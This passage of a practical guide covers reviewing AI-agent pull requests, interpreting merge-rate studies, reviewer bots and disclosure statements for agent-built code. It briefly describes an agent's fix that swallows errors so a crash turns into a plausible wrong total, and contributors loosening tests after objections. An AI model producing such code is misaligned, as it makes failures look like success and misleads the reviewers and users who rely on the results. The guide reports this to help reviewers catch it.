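The reviewer now reads the code and finds that the `try` block catches every kind of error and `continue` moves on to the next amount without reporting the error. Programmers call this swallowing an error. The crash has gone because the library now leaves out any amount it can't read, including the 1,250.00 that the user wanted it to count. *AIRA* (2026), a proposed checklist for auditing generated code, argues that AI-written code tends to fail in this quiet way, since a swallowed error looks like success. The argument is based on experience rather than measurement,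 but the pattern is easy to look for. In Python, a reviewer can search the diff for `except` and check what the user sees after each one.

### Looking outside the diff

At step 5, the reviewer searches the repository for other code that deals with commas in numbers:

```text
git grep 'replace(",", "")'
```

The search finds `parse_amount()`, which the library already uses to read invoices. This function removes the commas and still raises an error for "ten". The fix could have been one line, `result += parse_amount(text)`, without changing the old test. A reviewer can't see this from the diff alone, because it contains only what changed.

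Reviewers regularly have to supply knowledge about parts of the repository outside the change. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) checked 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something in the repository outside the change. In one comment, a reviewer at the Phoenix project pointed out that most people use a different version of the function the agent had documented. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic matching found only about 59% of such references in a validation sample.

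These comments were more common in larger repositories. The odds rose by a factor of 1.35 for every tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59), enough to raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%. Most of the rise came between small repositories, with fewer than about 300 code files, and mid-sized ones, with up to 3,000. Above that, the data are too imprecise to show whether the rise continues. After a correction for matching errors, the interval included no effect.

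Comments on human pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar rise, so the cause may not be that agents see only part of a large project. A simpler explanation is that a bigger project has more existing code for reviewers to point to. Either way, step 5 deserves more time in a project of 2,000 files than in one of 50. If the same function keeps coming up in reviews, maintainers could mention it in the contribution guide.

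In step 6, the reviewer returns to `pyproject.toml`. The request adds a package called `money-format`, but none of the code imports it. Perhaps the agent tried it, changed its approach and left it in. Everyone who installs the library would still have to download the package, and would be exposed if an attacker took it over. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites research by Twist which found that agents rarely add new dependencies, so a new one is unusual enough to need a reason. Changes to build scripts and release workflows need even more care, because they may run with the project's credentials.

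### Running the change and asking about it

The reviewer runs the new code on the user's statement, using a machine without credentials. The program finishes without a warning and reports a total of 50.00 instead of the correct 1,300.00. Before the change, the user got a crash and knew that something was wrong, but now the user gets a wrong total that looks believable.

The reviewer also tries an input that neither the issue nor the tests mention, such as "40.00 EUR", with the currency after the number. The new code silently drops this input too. With `parse_amount()`, the program would stop with an error, which is better than a wrong balance.

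The reviewer already knows enough to refuse the code, and step 8 helps them decide whether to ask for another version. A good question is one that the diff can't answer, such as why `total()` should continue after an amount it can't read. The contributor might reply that they assumed the unreadable rows were blank lines. That assumption is mistaken, but it's a real reason, which the reviewer can correct in one sentence. A reply that skipping bad rows "improves robustness" would apply to any swallowed error in any program, so it doesn't explain this one.

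If the contributor seems to understand, the reviewer asks them to call `parse_amount()`, restore the old test, make the new test expect exactly 1,260, and remove the package.

### Why merge rates say little about agents

A merge rate shows only how often projects accept changes, and a project may reject good code or merge bad code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons for these decisions. They read 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests, sampled from 9,799 closed agentic pull requests on which a person had commented.

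Only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent, such as broken tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected because of workflow constraints, meaning that the request was a duplicate, a newer change had replaced it, or activity on it had stopped. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found 23 requests that failed because of a problem with the service behind the agent, for example when Copilot reached its usage limit.

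The merge rate is also hard to interpret because it counts requests that needed a reviewer's help as successes for the agent. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, 15.4% of merged requests needed visible help. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half, the reviewer added commits.

This can change how agents compare. The table applies the sample's shares to all of Devin's and Codex's closed requests in the study.

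| Outcome | Devin | Codex |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Merged | 54% | 71% |
| Rejected, clear agent failure | 11% | 14% |
| Rejected, workflow constraint | 21% | 5% |
| Rejected, no visible reason | 14% | 10% |

Codex has a much higher merge rate than Devin. Devin's rate of clear failures is three points lower, but the sample is too small for that gap to mean much. If every unexplained rejection were an agent failure, the failure rates would be 25% for Devin and 24% for Codex. Most of the difference in merge rates therefore comes from how people use the two agents and how those projects handle their queues.

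Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 28.3% of 33,707 agentic pull requests were merged within a minute of opening, which is too little time to review the code. In most of these cases, the operator was probably merging their own agent's work and had either read it beforehand or not read it at all.

Tests don't seem to influence the decision to merge much either. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) report in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* that agents' pull requests with tests are larger and take longer, but projects merge them at about the same rate as those without.

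### Agents and people compared

Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, a figure that is often quoted. The requests are from February to April 2025, the tool's first months, so the figure is now out of date. Maintainers merged 91.0% of a comparison set of 567 human requests by the same people in the same projects. The people who used Claude Code were therefore already contributors, and the 83.8% was never a good guide to how often projects merge a stranger's request. Maintainers gave no explanation for 64.1% of the 92 Claude Code requests they rejected.

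Of the merged agentic pull requests, 54.9% needed no revision, which is close to the 58.5% for pull requests written by people. When developers revised the agent's work before merging it, 47.7% of the revisions included bug fixes and 29.0% changed documentation.

Later comparisons differ widely. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests for the files that describe a project's servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of the human pull requests, 76.3% of those that disclosed an agent and 87.4% of those that used an agent without disclosing it. The last figure is highest because undisclosed agents worked mostly in projects that merge nearly everything. Within the same repositories, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for undisclosed agents than for people, and 10 points lower for disclosed agents.

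*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in five repositories, where nearly all the agents' requests came from Devin. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the people's. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Among approved requests, the merge rates were nearly equal, at 95% for agents and 96% for people.

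Multiplying these figures shows where the 39-point gap comes from. About 33% of the agents' requests and 51% of the people's were both approved and merged, a difference of 18 points. The other 21 points come from requests merged without outside approval, mostly by people who merged their own work. An agent that can't merge its own code will have a lower merge rate than a maintainer who can, even if their code is equally good. In one case from the crewAI project, the same deletion was merged when submitted under a person's name but stalled under a bot account.

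Merge rates also rise with human involvement. The differences reported in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) imply that projects merged about 48% of requests when the agent was both author and committer, 64% when a person committed the agent's code, and 82% when a person was both author and committer. People may improve the code, or they may get involved only in requests that were already likely to be merged.

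### Predicting how much work a review will take

Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict which agentic pull requests would be in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. It used only information available when a request arrives, mainly the size of the change and the types of files. On later requests from the same data, it reached an AUC of 0.96. This is the chance that the model ranks a random request from the top fifth above a random one from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On repositories that were not in the training data, the AUC fell to 0.83, compared with 0.65 for size alone. A model that used only the descriptions did no better than guessing (0.52).

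A maintainer who used the model to flag 20 out of 100 pull requests would catch about 14 of the 20 that take the most effort to review. This can help them decide which requests to split up or leave until they have more time. Dao and colleagues recommend flagging requests that add more than 500 lines and closing complex ones that come without a plan. They acknowledge that a size limit can count against a large change that is necessary.

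Exact predictions work much less well. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) describes models that explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in the time until the merge. Their predictions of merge time were off by 24 hours on average. Reviewers' workloads and habits probably affect comments and merge time more than anything in the pull request does.

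The model is barely better at predicting acceptance than always guessing "merged". Its reported F1 is 0.958, where 1 is perfect, while always guessing "merged" scores 0.957 on the same data because projects merged nearly all of those requests. Such a model should not be used to reject requests.

### What reviewer bots can and can't check

Reviewer bots are AI tools that comment on pull requests automatically, and they now do much of the visible reviewing of agents' work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Among requests with any review, people were the only reviewers of 8% of the agents' requests and 25% of the human ones. The shares with at least one human reviewer were much closer, at 42% and 47%. Even so, a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions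 to a bot or agent, such as to fix the formatting. An agent's pull request may therefore be labelled "reviewed" even though no person has assessed the code.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Over 95% of the review bots' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. People did this too, but they also asked what the author intended, requested tests and explained how the project works. Developers adopted 56.5% of people's code suggestions and 16.6% of the bots'. When adopted, the bots' suggestions increased the code's length and complexity more than people's did.

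More bot comments don't mean a better review. Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues studied 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 pull requests written by agents in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (April 2026). They had a language model score each comment for relevance, clarity and conciseness. Pull requests with more bot comments tended to take longer to merge (a correlation of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and their comments were on average less relevant (−0.20) and less clear (−0.19).

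These links are weak, and the size of the change could explain part of them, since large changes attract more comments and take longer anyway. Fatima and colleagues conclude that comment quality has no meaningful link with the outcome. The two correlations they found with acceptance, −0.09 for relevance and 0.06 for conciseness, have opposite signs and are too small to be of practical use. It's still sensible to set a bot to report only a few serious problems, because someone has to read whatever it posts.

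Chowdhury and Ferdous found that projects merged 45.2% of agent-written pull requests that only bots had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. They attribute the gap to noisy bot comments, because in 60% of the closed bot-only requests fewer than a third of the comments raised a substantive problem. But they didn't check the comments on the merged requests, which may have been just as noisy. Maintainers may also leave requests that look hopeless to the bots.

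Most of these data are from 2025, and reviewer bots have since improved along with the models behind them. De Icaza's AI reviewers, for example, now find design flaws and rare side effects in SwiftTerm. In the bank-statement request, a good bot could flag the swallowed error, the weaker assertions and the unused package, and might find `parse_amount()`. Chowdhury and Ferdous recommend using bots for narrow checks like these and requiring a person to approve each merge.

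A bot can't decide whether the library should stop at an unreadable amount or skip it with a warning, because that depends on what the maintainers have promised their users. The maintainers also have to decide whether they want the change and can maintain it for years. A person should run the program too, at least when a wrong result would cause serious problems.

It also matters which agent does the review. When an agent reviewed agent-written code in Zhong and colleagues' data, it was the agent that had written the code in 94% of the conversations. An agent that misunderstood an issue when writing a fix may well misunderstand it again when reviewing. A different model is a better choice, although it may miss some of the same problems.

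### When to stop and when to rewrite

Some pull requests should not get a full review. Sam Saffron of Discourse, which makes forum software, divides AI-assisted changes into prototypes, which only demonstrate an idea, and changes that are ready for review. A change is ready when the contributor has read every line, run the tests and is willing to vouch for the result. In *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, Saffron advises maintainers to set a time limit for the first look at a large change and use that time to decide which kind it is. If it's a prototype, Saffron says they should close it and point the contributor to the forum rather than write a hundred comments on code that took minutes to generate.

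Other requests go wrong during the review. The reviewer should consider stopping when:

- the contributor answers every comment with a pasted model reply that repeats the comment, agrees with it and leaves the question open
- a new version fixes what the reviewer mentioned and breaks something that worked before
- the diff gets bigger with each round, although the problem hasn't changed
- the contributor loosens another test after the reviewer has objected to the first
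- the reviewer has asked the same question twice and still doesn't know what the code is meant to do.

One reply pasted from a model isn't enough to judge a contributor by, since they might be using the model to write better English. When every reply is pasted, the reviewer might as well prompt an agent directly.

Some contributors stop responding. Dao and colleagues suggest closing a request after 14 days without an answer. They found this kind of abandonment in only 3.8% of 2,364 agentic requests that had received human feedback, so it's a smaller problem than bad revisions. However, their definition excludes requests that are still open but forgotten.

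Before asking for another round, the reviewer can compare the expected time to reach a merge with the time it would take to write the fix. As with a full review, the expected time is the time per round divided by the chance that a round ends in a merge. With half-hour rounds and a 50% chance, that is 1 hour. After two failed rounds, the reviewer may put the chance nearer 20%, which raises the expected time to 2.5 hours. Time already spent doesn't count in this comparison, though the reviewer may be tempted to continue because of it.

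For the bank statements, a maintainer could make all four changes in about 15 minutes, so doing that from the start would take less work than asking for another version. Asking makes sense only if the contributor is likely to learn from it and come back. When a large change is mostly right, asking for another version is often better, because a maintainer who rewrote it would first have to understand code that the contributor should already know.

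A maintainer who rewrites a change can keep the contributor's bug reproduction, correct the new test and credit the contributor for both. Alternatively, the maintainer can push the last few fixes to the contributor's branch, as reviewers did in 16 of the 49 merged Copilot pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read. Someone else still needs to review the maintainer's version, particularly if an agent wrote that too.

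## Disclosing that agents wrote the code

A diff doesn't show whether anyone read the code before submitting it. Usually only the person who ran the agent knows, so maintainers and users depend on what that person chooses to disclose. A useful disclosure covers four facts:

- which tool the author used
- how much of the code the tool wrote
- what a person has read and tested
- who will fix faults.

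Many disclosures name only the tool, and readers have to guess the rest.

### Naming the tool doesn't show who read the code

Sean Corfield, who maintains several libraries for the programming language Clojure, credits GitHub Copilot as a co-author on most commits. In *My AI Usage Statement* (2026), Corfield explains that the code editor VS Code normally adds this credit only for code that an agent generated. Corfield changed the setting to include auto-complete suggestions, so a commit may name Copilot just because Copilot finished a sentence in the documentation. Corfield reads every line before publishing and accepts responsibility for any errors.

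Knorke is an app in the official store of Nextcloud, a platform for storing and sharing files on your own server. Penfrat (2026) posted a screenshot of the app's description, in which the maintainer calls Knorke "vibe-coded". Claude Code wrote the code, the tests, the documentation and the German translation. The maintainer sets the goals, makes the product decisions and tries the app in a browser.

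| | Copilot credit on a commit | Corfield's statement | Knorke's description |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tool | Copilot | Mostly Copilot, sometimes Claude | Claude Code |
| How much it wrote | Not stated | Mostly auto-complete, with larger parts listed | Code, tests, documentation and translation |
| What a person read and tested | Not stated | Corfield reads every line | Maintainer tries the app; no independent human code review, no security audit |
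| Who will fix faults | Not stated | Corfield accepts responsibility for errors | Not stated |

Someone who avoids every project that names an AI tool would avoid both projects, although a person has read all of Corfield's code and perhaps none of Knorke's.

Readers also can't tell from the word "vibe-coded" whether a person has read the code. Corfield uses it for one small project, a script that lists editor settings, because Copilot wrote it and has made all the changes since. But Corfield's promise to read every line seems to cover this project too. Knorke's description is more specific, but "no independent human code review" leaves open whether the maintainer has looked at any of the code.

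### Stating how much the agent wrote

It is often hard to say how much of the work an agent did. In *codeberg divides*, Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, admits that he cannot assign authorship percentages to recent projects. If an agent writes a function, a person rewrites half of it and the agent then tidies the result, any percentage would be a guess.

Some projects ask for disclosure only when AI use was "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful". Hora and Robbes criticise these terms as vague, and two honest contributors could easily interpret them differently. Other projects have contributors choose from three levels. Hora and colleagues describe three such schemes in their study of 281 AI policies.

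| Project | Most AI | Middle level | Least AI |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| picoclaw, an AI assistant | AI wrote the code; the contributor reviewed and validated it | AI wrote a draft; the contributor changed it significantly | The contributor led; AI made suggestions or did nothing |
| kornia, a computer-vision library | An agent produced most of the code or the pull request | AI helped, for example with auto-complete or drafts | No AI |
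| shap, a library for explaining models' predictions | Claude worked independently | Claude followed the user's directions | Claude gave advice, which the user carried out |

These similar-looking levels measure different things. Kornia's are about who produced the code, while shap's are more about who made the decisions. Picoclaw's top level is for code that the contributor has reviewed, so someone who skipped the review has no honest option. That may be deliberate, since picoclaw's maintainers don't want such code. But maintainers who want to find out how much of the code their contributors read should ask about it separately.

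Kornia acknowledges that the boundary between its upper two levels is unclear and promises not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong one. The promise is worth copying, because contributors who fear a penalty will probably understate what the agent did.

Shap has an instruction file that tells Claude to track its own contributions. Terraform, a tool for managing servers and networks, also asks agents directly to disclose their involvement, according to Hora and Robbes. This takes the operator no effort and can work even if the operator never opens the contribution guide. But the agent can't record whether a person reads the code after the session ends, so the operator still has to add that.

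### README, pull request or trailer

Users are most likely to see a disclosure in the README, a project's introductory page. It can cover all four facts, but it describes the project as a whole and goes out of date as the code changes. A pull request description suits reviewers better because it concerns one change and they read it before the code. However, GitHub stores the description outside the project's history, so a copy of the repository won't include it.

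A trailer is a labelled line at the end of a commit message. It stays with the commit when the commit is copied, and programs can search for it, but it has room for little more than the tool's name.

Hora and colleagues found 105 disclosure locations in the policies, of which 64.7% were pull request descriptions and 26.7% were commit messages. Some projects require disclosure in both places. For contributions to its server, for example, Nextcloud requires a declaration in the pull request and an `Assisted-by` trailer on each affected commit.

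Projects have conflicting rules for trailers. Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts `Co-authored-by`, which many agents add by default. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, forbids that form and requires `Assisted-by` with the names of the agent and model. Requests tells contributors to delete any AI co-author lines and take full ownership of the code. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, bans AI trailers and asks contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request instead, according to a guide by Scientific Python, a community of scientific software developers.

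An operator who keeps an agent's default attribution trailer may break a project's rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) is a census of the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among those with rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbid AI attribution and 3.5% require it. A project that bans attribution in commits may still ask for disclosure elsewhere, so a ban doesn't necessarily mean the project wants to hide AI use.

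Scientific Python recommends `Assisted-by` because the person remains the author and the agent is a tool. It also wants the model named, so that a reviewer can use a model from a different family to help check the code. The Linux kernel project recently dropped its requirement to name the model, to avoid giving companies free advertising. For a reviewer, the name is probably worth the advertising. In a project without its own rules, the commit message for the `parse()` fix might be:

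```text
Make parse() raise an error on empty input

Claude Code wrote the fix and the test. I read both and ran
the whole test suite. Input with only spaces works as before.

Assisted-by: Claude Code:<model>
```

### What projects require and what people disclose

Hora and colleagues found that 48.8% of the 281 policies require disclosure, 4.6% say it isn't needed and 46.6% don't mention it. In Hora and Robbes's earlier sample of 118 policies, a similar 51% required it. Among the policies that say disclosure isn't needed, the one for the database ClickHouse compares AI to a keyboard. The maintainers of goose, itself a coding agent, write that it would be odd if a contributor hadn't used AI.

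No common format has emerged. Meilisearch, a search engine, requires disclosure without explaining where or how. Across the policies, Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements for what a disclosure should contain:

- a description of how the contributor used AI (46%)
- the agent's name (32.8%)
- the extent of AI use (13%)
- the model version (7.4%)
- the AI-generated code itself (0.8%).

None of these categories specifically covers what a person read or who will fix faults, though a description of AI use could include both. Many projects require contributors to understand and test their code. Adding one question to the pull request template about which parts they read and what they ran would make that rule easier to apply.

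Contributors disclose AI use far less often than the policies might suggest. In the slop study by Raskin and colleagues, 13.9% of flagged pull requests had a disclosure, or 15.5% including those where the contributor disclosed after a maintainer asked. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 48.8%, which is a share of policies rather than pull requests. Some flagged requests may also have contained no AI code or gone to projects that don't ask for disclosure. Still, maintainers usually don't get a disclosure with the requests where it would help them most.

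Raskin and colleagues found only seven cases in which maintainers gave an AI signature as the reason for flagging a request. However, maintainers often gave no reason, and in a project that bans AI, disclosing its use is enough to get a request closed.

Disclosure is also rare in ordinary pull requests. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined 11 quantum-computing projects and 8 other scientific Python projects. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median project of the other group. All eight projects in that group ask for disclosure in their templates, but only three of the quantum projects do. Asking for disclosure may help, though the two groups differ in other ways and nobody knows how many of the pull requests involved AI. If a quarter of them did, a rate of 4.56% would mean that fewer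 than one in five of the pull requests involving AI disclosed it.

A few people or a default setting can account for much of what is disclosed. In one of the 19 projects, half of the commits from 2026 had a disclosure, but one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. For *Developers and Generative AI*, Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for text suggesting that a developer had used Copilot. About 93% of the 32,651 commits, issues and pull requests they found contained standard wording, such as a note that Copilot adds when it writes a summary. Tool makers could make disclosure much more common by changing a default, but an automatic note can't show what a person has read.

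Because so few projects disclose AI code, the lack of a disclosure is weak evidence that a project has none. Suppose people used agents to build 60 of 100 new projects, and 20 of those 60 disclose it. Then 40 of the 80 projects that don't mention AI still contain code from agents, so a user who picks one of the 80 to avoid such code would succeed only half the time.

### Why reviewers and users want to know

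Disclosure can help a reviewer decide how carefully to read a change. Yang and colleagues call this "review calibration" and cite GitHub's Spec Kit, a toolkit for planning software with AI. According to its policy, it's harder without disclosure "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". Electron's maintainers similarly say they don't use disclosure to police which tools people use.

The name of the tool alone is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a change needs. Maintainers still have to review human-written changes, and an agent-written change that its operator has read closely may be safer than a hurried human one. Reviewers also seem to want more than the name. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and those who judged AI-authored pull requests valued clear statements of ownership and information about where the code came from. The survey asked what reviewers find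 important but didn't observe how they review.

Users want disclosure for different reasons. On a chat forum for Clojure developers, Corfield saw some people refuse any project with AI involvement, while others avoided only vibe-coded ones. Both groups wanted maintainers to be open about their use of AI. A user who stores private files in a Nextcloud app has good reason to care that nobody has audited its security, whatever they think of AI.

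Disclosure may also be useful years later. If a model has reproduced somebody else's code almost word for word, a record of which commits came from an agent shows the project where to start looking.

### The penalty for honesty

Penfrat responded to Knorke's openness with a post that calls the app one of the worst uses of AI in software development, with "zero #oversight or #accountability", and accuses the maintainer of shifting responsibility to the user. Part of this criticism is fair, because telling users to evaluate the app themselves doesn't make it any safer, and most of them can't audit code. That doesn't settle whether such a disclaimer removes the maintainer's responsibility. But Penfrat could make the criticism only because the maintainer had disclosed the facts, and another app in the store might have the same weaknesses without its maintainer disclosing them.

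Users of NixOS, a version of Linux, argued about the same problem in a forum thread called *Policy on vibe coded nix tools?*. One tool's author had tested and adjusted it and disclosed its origins, but the first comment was still snide. The author pointed out that nothing prevents other people from leaving out that a language model helped them.

Earlier in the thread, a critic called the phrase "computer assisted" misleading for a tool that a language model wrote. They would have ignored a clearly labelled project, and now check repositories for signs such as a co-author line for Claude or a `CLAUDE.md` file. They wanted NixOS to require labels, with a warning for the first violation and a ban for the second. Another user suggested a neutral line at the end of a post, because a label in the title could feel like a mark of shame.

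A plain label might have prevented much of this argument, since the critic objected to the wording as well as to the AI. In return, people who dislike AI should leave labelled projects alone.

Some communities instead exclude projects that involve AI. On 24 October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum where developers present their projects, banned projects that use AI, are made by AI or are intended for AI. *'Tokens Are Cheap'* (Pearl, 2026) describes one of the rules as forbidding obvious use of AI. A project that discloses its use of AI in the README clearly breaks that rule, but it may pass if its author removes every trace of that use.

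The moderators also excluded projects less than a year old, posts from new Reddit accounts and people who don't speak English. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the rules set requirements for a project's audience and number of contributors. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the rules shut out developers who work alone. The moderators promised to revisit the rules, but by 27 October it was still unclear which exceptions they would make.

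Critics of the ban pointed out that many central open-source projects now contain AI-written code. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had announced earlier that month that he used Claude Code to write code for the kernel. One user started r/TrueOpenSource, an alternative forum that tolerates AI, and the r/opensource moderator who announced the ban wished it well.

Authors who disclose agent use can lose their hosting too. According to Slashdot's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency and LLM-Generated Code Projects*, Codeberg's community voted to ban projects with substantially machine-generated code. Communities like Codeberg and r/opensource are free to choose what they host or promote. But if they find most violations through authors' own disclosures, they will mainly exclude honest people and give everyone else a reason not to disclose.

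### Judging the code directly

Opponents of disclosure also argue that people should judge the code and ignore its origin. Corfield does this with incoming pull requests, reading each one line by line and rejecting substandard work whether or not AI was involved. Every pull request must include tests and documentation.

This works for a maintainer who reads everything anyway. It's much harder for someone choosing between two apps with 20,000 lines of code each, or for a maintainer with a hundred requests in the queue. They need information before they decide what to read, and the author can provide it in a minute. The argument does show that projects shouldn't reject good code merely because of a disclosure. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, has a sensible policy. There is "no penalty for using AI tools", but maintainers reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed use. Anyone under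 suspicion should get a chance to reply first.

### What experiments show about bias

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested whether disclosing AI use affects how reviewers judge code. They had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly varied the supposed author's job title and whether a sentence said that AI had assisted or that the author had used no AI.

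Reviewers rated the author's competence 0.034 standard deviations lower with the AI sentence (95% interval −0.130 to +0.061), which is indistinguishable from no effect. The job title did affect the rating, which was 0.178 standard deviations higher for identical code when the author was supposedly a principal engineer rather than a junior one.

Earlier experiments were less reassuring. Butler and colleagues cite a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. A penalty that large would lie well outside Butler and colleagues' interval. Nearly all of it came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas 97.8% of the participants at Microsoft used AI to write code, which probably explains much of the difference.

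The Microsoft result is a weak guide for someone who publishes a project built in YOLO mode. The disclosure described AI as an assistant to a human author, not as the author of code that nobody had read. It took up much of the short commit message but wasn't highlighted, and Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each participant had noticed it. They also compared a disclosure with an explicit denial, while authors in real projects usually choose between a disclosure and silence. Forums like r/opensource attract people with much stronger views on AI than Microsoft's engineers.

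In another experiment, reported in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) measured attention by tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as coming from a language model. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled parts, by up to 60% for a complex 25-line section. The length of their eye movements didn't change, which suggests they weren't reading in finer detail.

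This is some evidence that disclosure affects reviewers' effort, as its supporters hope, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers found more faults. Longer looks may help, since earlier research linked spending more time looking at faulty code to finding more bugs. But if the label makes reviewers slower without making them more accurate, the extra time is wasted.

The labels also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Some checked the code against the prompt, and others read the prompt as documentation. The operator of an unattended run could therefore paste the written task into the pull request. This takes no extra work and lets a reviewer see whether the agent misunderstood the task or the operator asked for the wrong thing.

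### A model statement for a project built in YOLO mode

Suppose someone has used an agent to build a small program that adds up bank statements, and wants to publish it. The README could include this statement:

```text
HOW THIS PROJECT WAS MADE (version 0.3, 5 December 2026)
Tool:   Claude Code, in YOLO mode inside a container.
Wrote:  All code and tests. I wrote the tasks and this statement.
Read:   I read src/amounts.py. Nobody has read the other 14 files.
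Tested: I checked the totals of 12 statements from my own bank.
        No security audit.
Faults: Report them under Issues. I plan to fix wrong totals
        until June 2027, but I may not add features.
```

**The heading** gives a version and a date because the agent could rewrite much of the program within a day. The author should update the statement with every release, and a reader who finds an old date knows not to rely on the rest of the statement.

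**Tool** names the agent and how it ran. These settings tell users little about the code, so they can't replace the "Read" line.

**Wrote** lists the parts the agent produced, and a list is easier to get right than a percentage. It mentions the tests because tests written by the same agent are a weaker check on its code.

**Read** is the most useful line for judging risk. It shows which file a person read and that nobody has read the others. "Reviewed" would be less clear, since it could mean review by a person or by another model. If the agent later changes `src/amounts.py`, the author has to read it again or edit this line.

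**Tested** describes what the author checked, which tells users more than "fully tested" would. Someone with an account at a different bank can see that nobody has tried that bank's format, and can compare a few totals by hand first.

Knorke's description is missing one line, **Faults**, in which an author states where to report problems, which ones they plan to fix and for how long. An author who doesn't intend to fix anything can write that instead, so users know they would have to repair the program themselves or find another one.

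## Deciding whether to rely on a project that agents built

Even an honest README contains only what the author knows about the code. Users still have to decide whether that's enough, usually without being able to read the program themselves. The decision depends largely on whether they would notice a fault and could undo the damage. Someone editing holiday photos sees most faults on the screen and can go back to the original file, but a print shop may discover a wrong colour only after printing 5,000 copies.

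### ArtCraft's copies of Adobe's programs

On 3 October 2026, the developer Brandon Thomas announced, "I've vibe coded replacements to 7 of Adobe's apps in Rust" (quoted in Livet, 2026, *C'est historique, le développement logiciel est entièrement automatisable*). The oldest repository was three days old. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, he built the apps out of frustration with Adobe's cancellation fees. The suite, ArtCraft, is free and open source. PhotoCraft copies Photoshop, LightCraft copies Lightroom, and within about a week there were also copies of Word, Excel and AutoCAD.

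*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports 11,760 commits and 2.6 million lines of Rust in the suite's first 12 days. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI tool. Each app had an instruction file that told agents to work autonomously and ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets. At 400 lines an hour, reading all that code once would have taken about 69 people eight hours a day for all 12 days, so it's very unlikely that people read most of it.

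Thomas promoted the apps on Reddit with a projection that they would reach roughly 100% parity with the originals within a month. Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude* put that target in its headline. But InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that Thomas then said on Hacker News that the project was not "anywhere close to ready". According to its own roadmap, PhotoCraft was only 45% ready for real work, and agents would need another 2,300 to 4,100 hours to match Photoshop fully.

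Ten agents running around the clock would complete those hours of work in 10 to 17 days, so a month may have looked realistic. But the estimate covers only the agents' work, not the time people need to check whether the result is right.

The project's website was also inconsistent about whether the program was ready to use. ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft* promised that users would be "Productive on day one", while ArtCraft's *Crafting Apps* labelled the same program "Early alpha", a stage at which users should expect missing features and serious bugs.

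The table shows six of the 12 apps that Malo and colleagues counted on 12 October. The readiness figures are the project's own estimates.

| App | Program it copies | Lines of code | Commits crediting AI | Successful automated runs | Ready for real work |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| PhotoCraft | Photoshop | 443,000 | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| VectorCraft | Illustrator | 371,000 | 50% | 87% | 62% |
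| LightCraft | Lightroom | 209,000 | 69% | 59% | 61% |
| WordCraft | Word | 155,000 | 88% | 70% | 60% |
| CADCraft | AutoCAD | 146,000 | 83% | 57% | 38% |
| SoundCraft | Pro Tools | 73,000 | 44% | 54% | 40% |

The share of AI commits doesn't help in choosing an app, because its correlation with readiness across all 12 apps is only 0.04. The automated runs are also hard to interpret, because they include checks on incoming pull requests, where a failed run may mean that the tests caught a bad change.

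Users also can't learn much from a readiness of 45% about whether the program suits their own work. It may already do everything one person needs but lack the one feature another can't work without.

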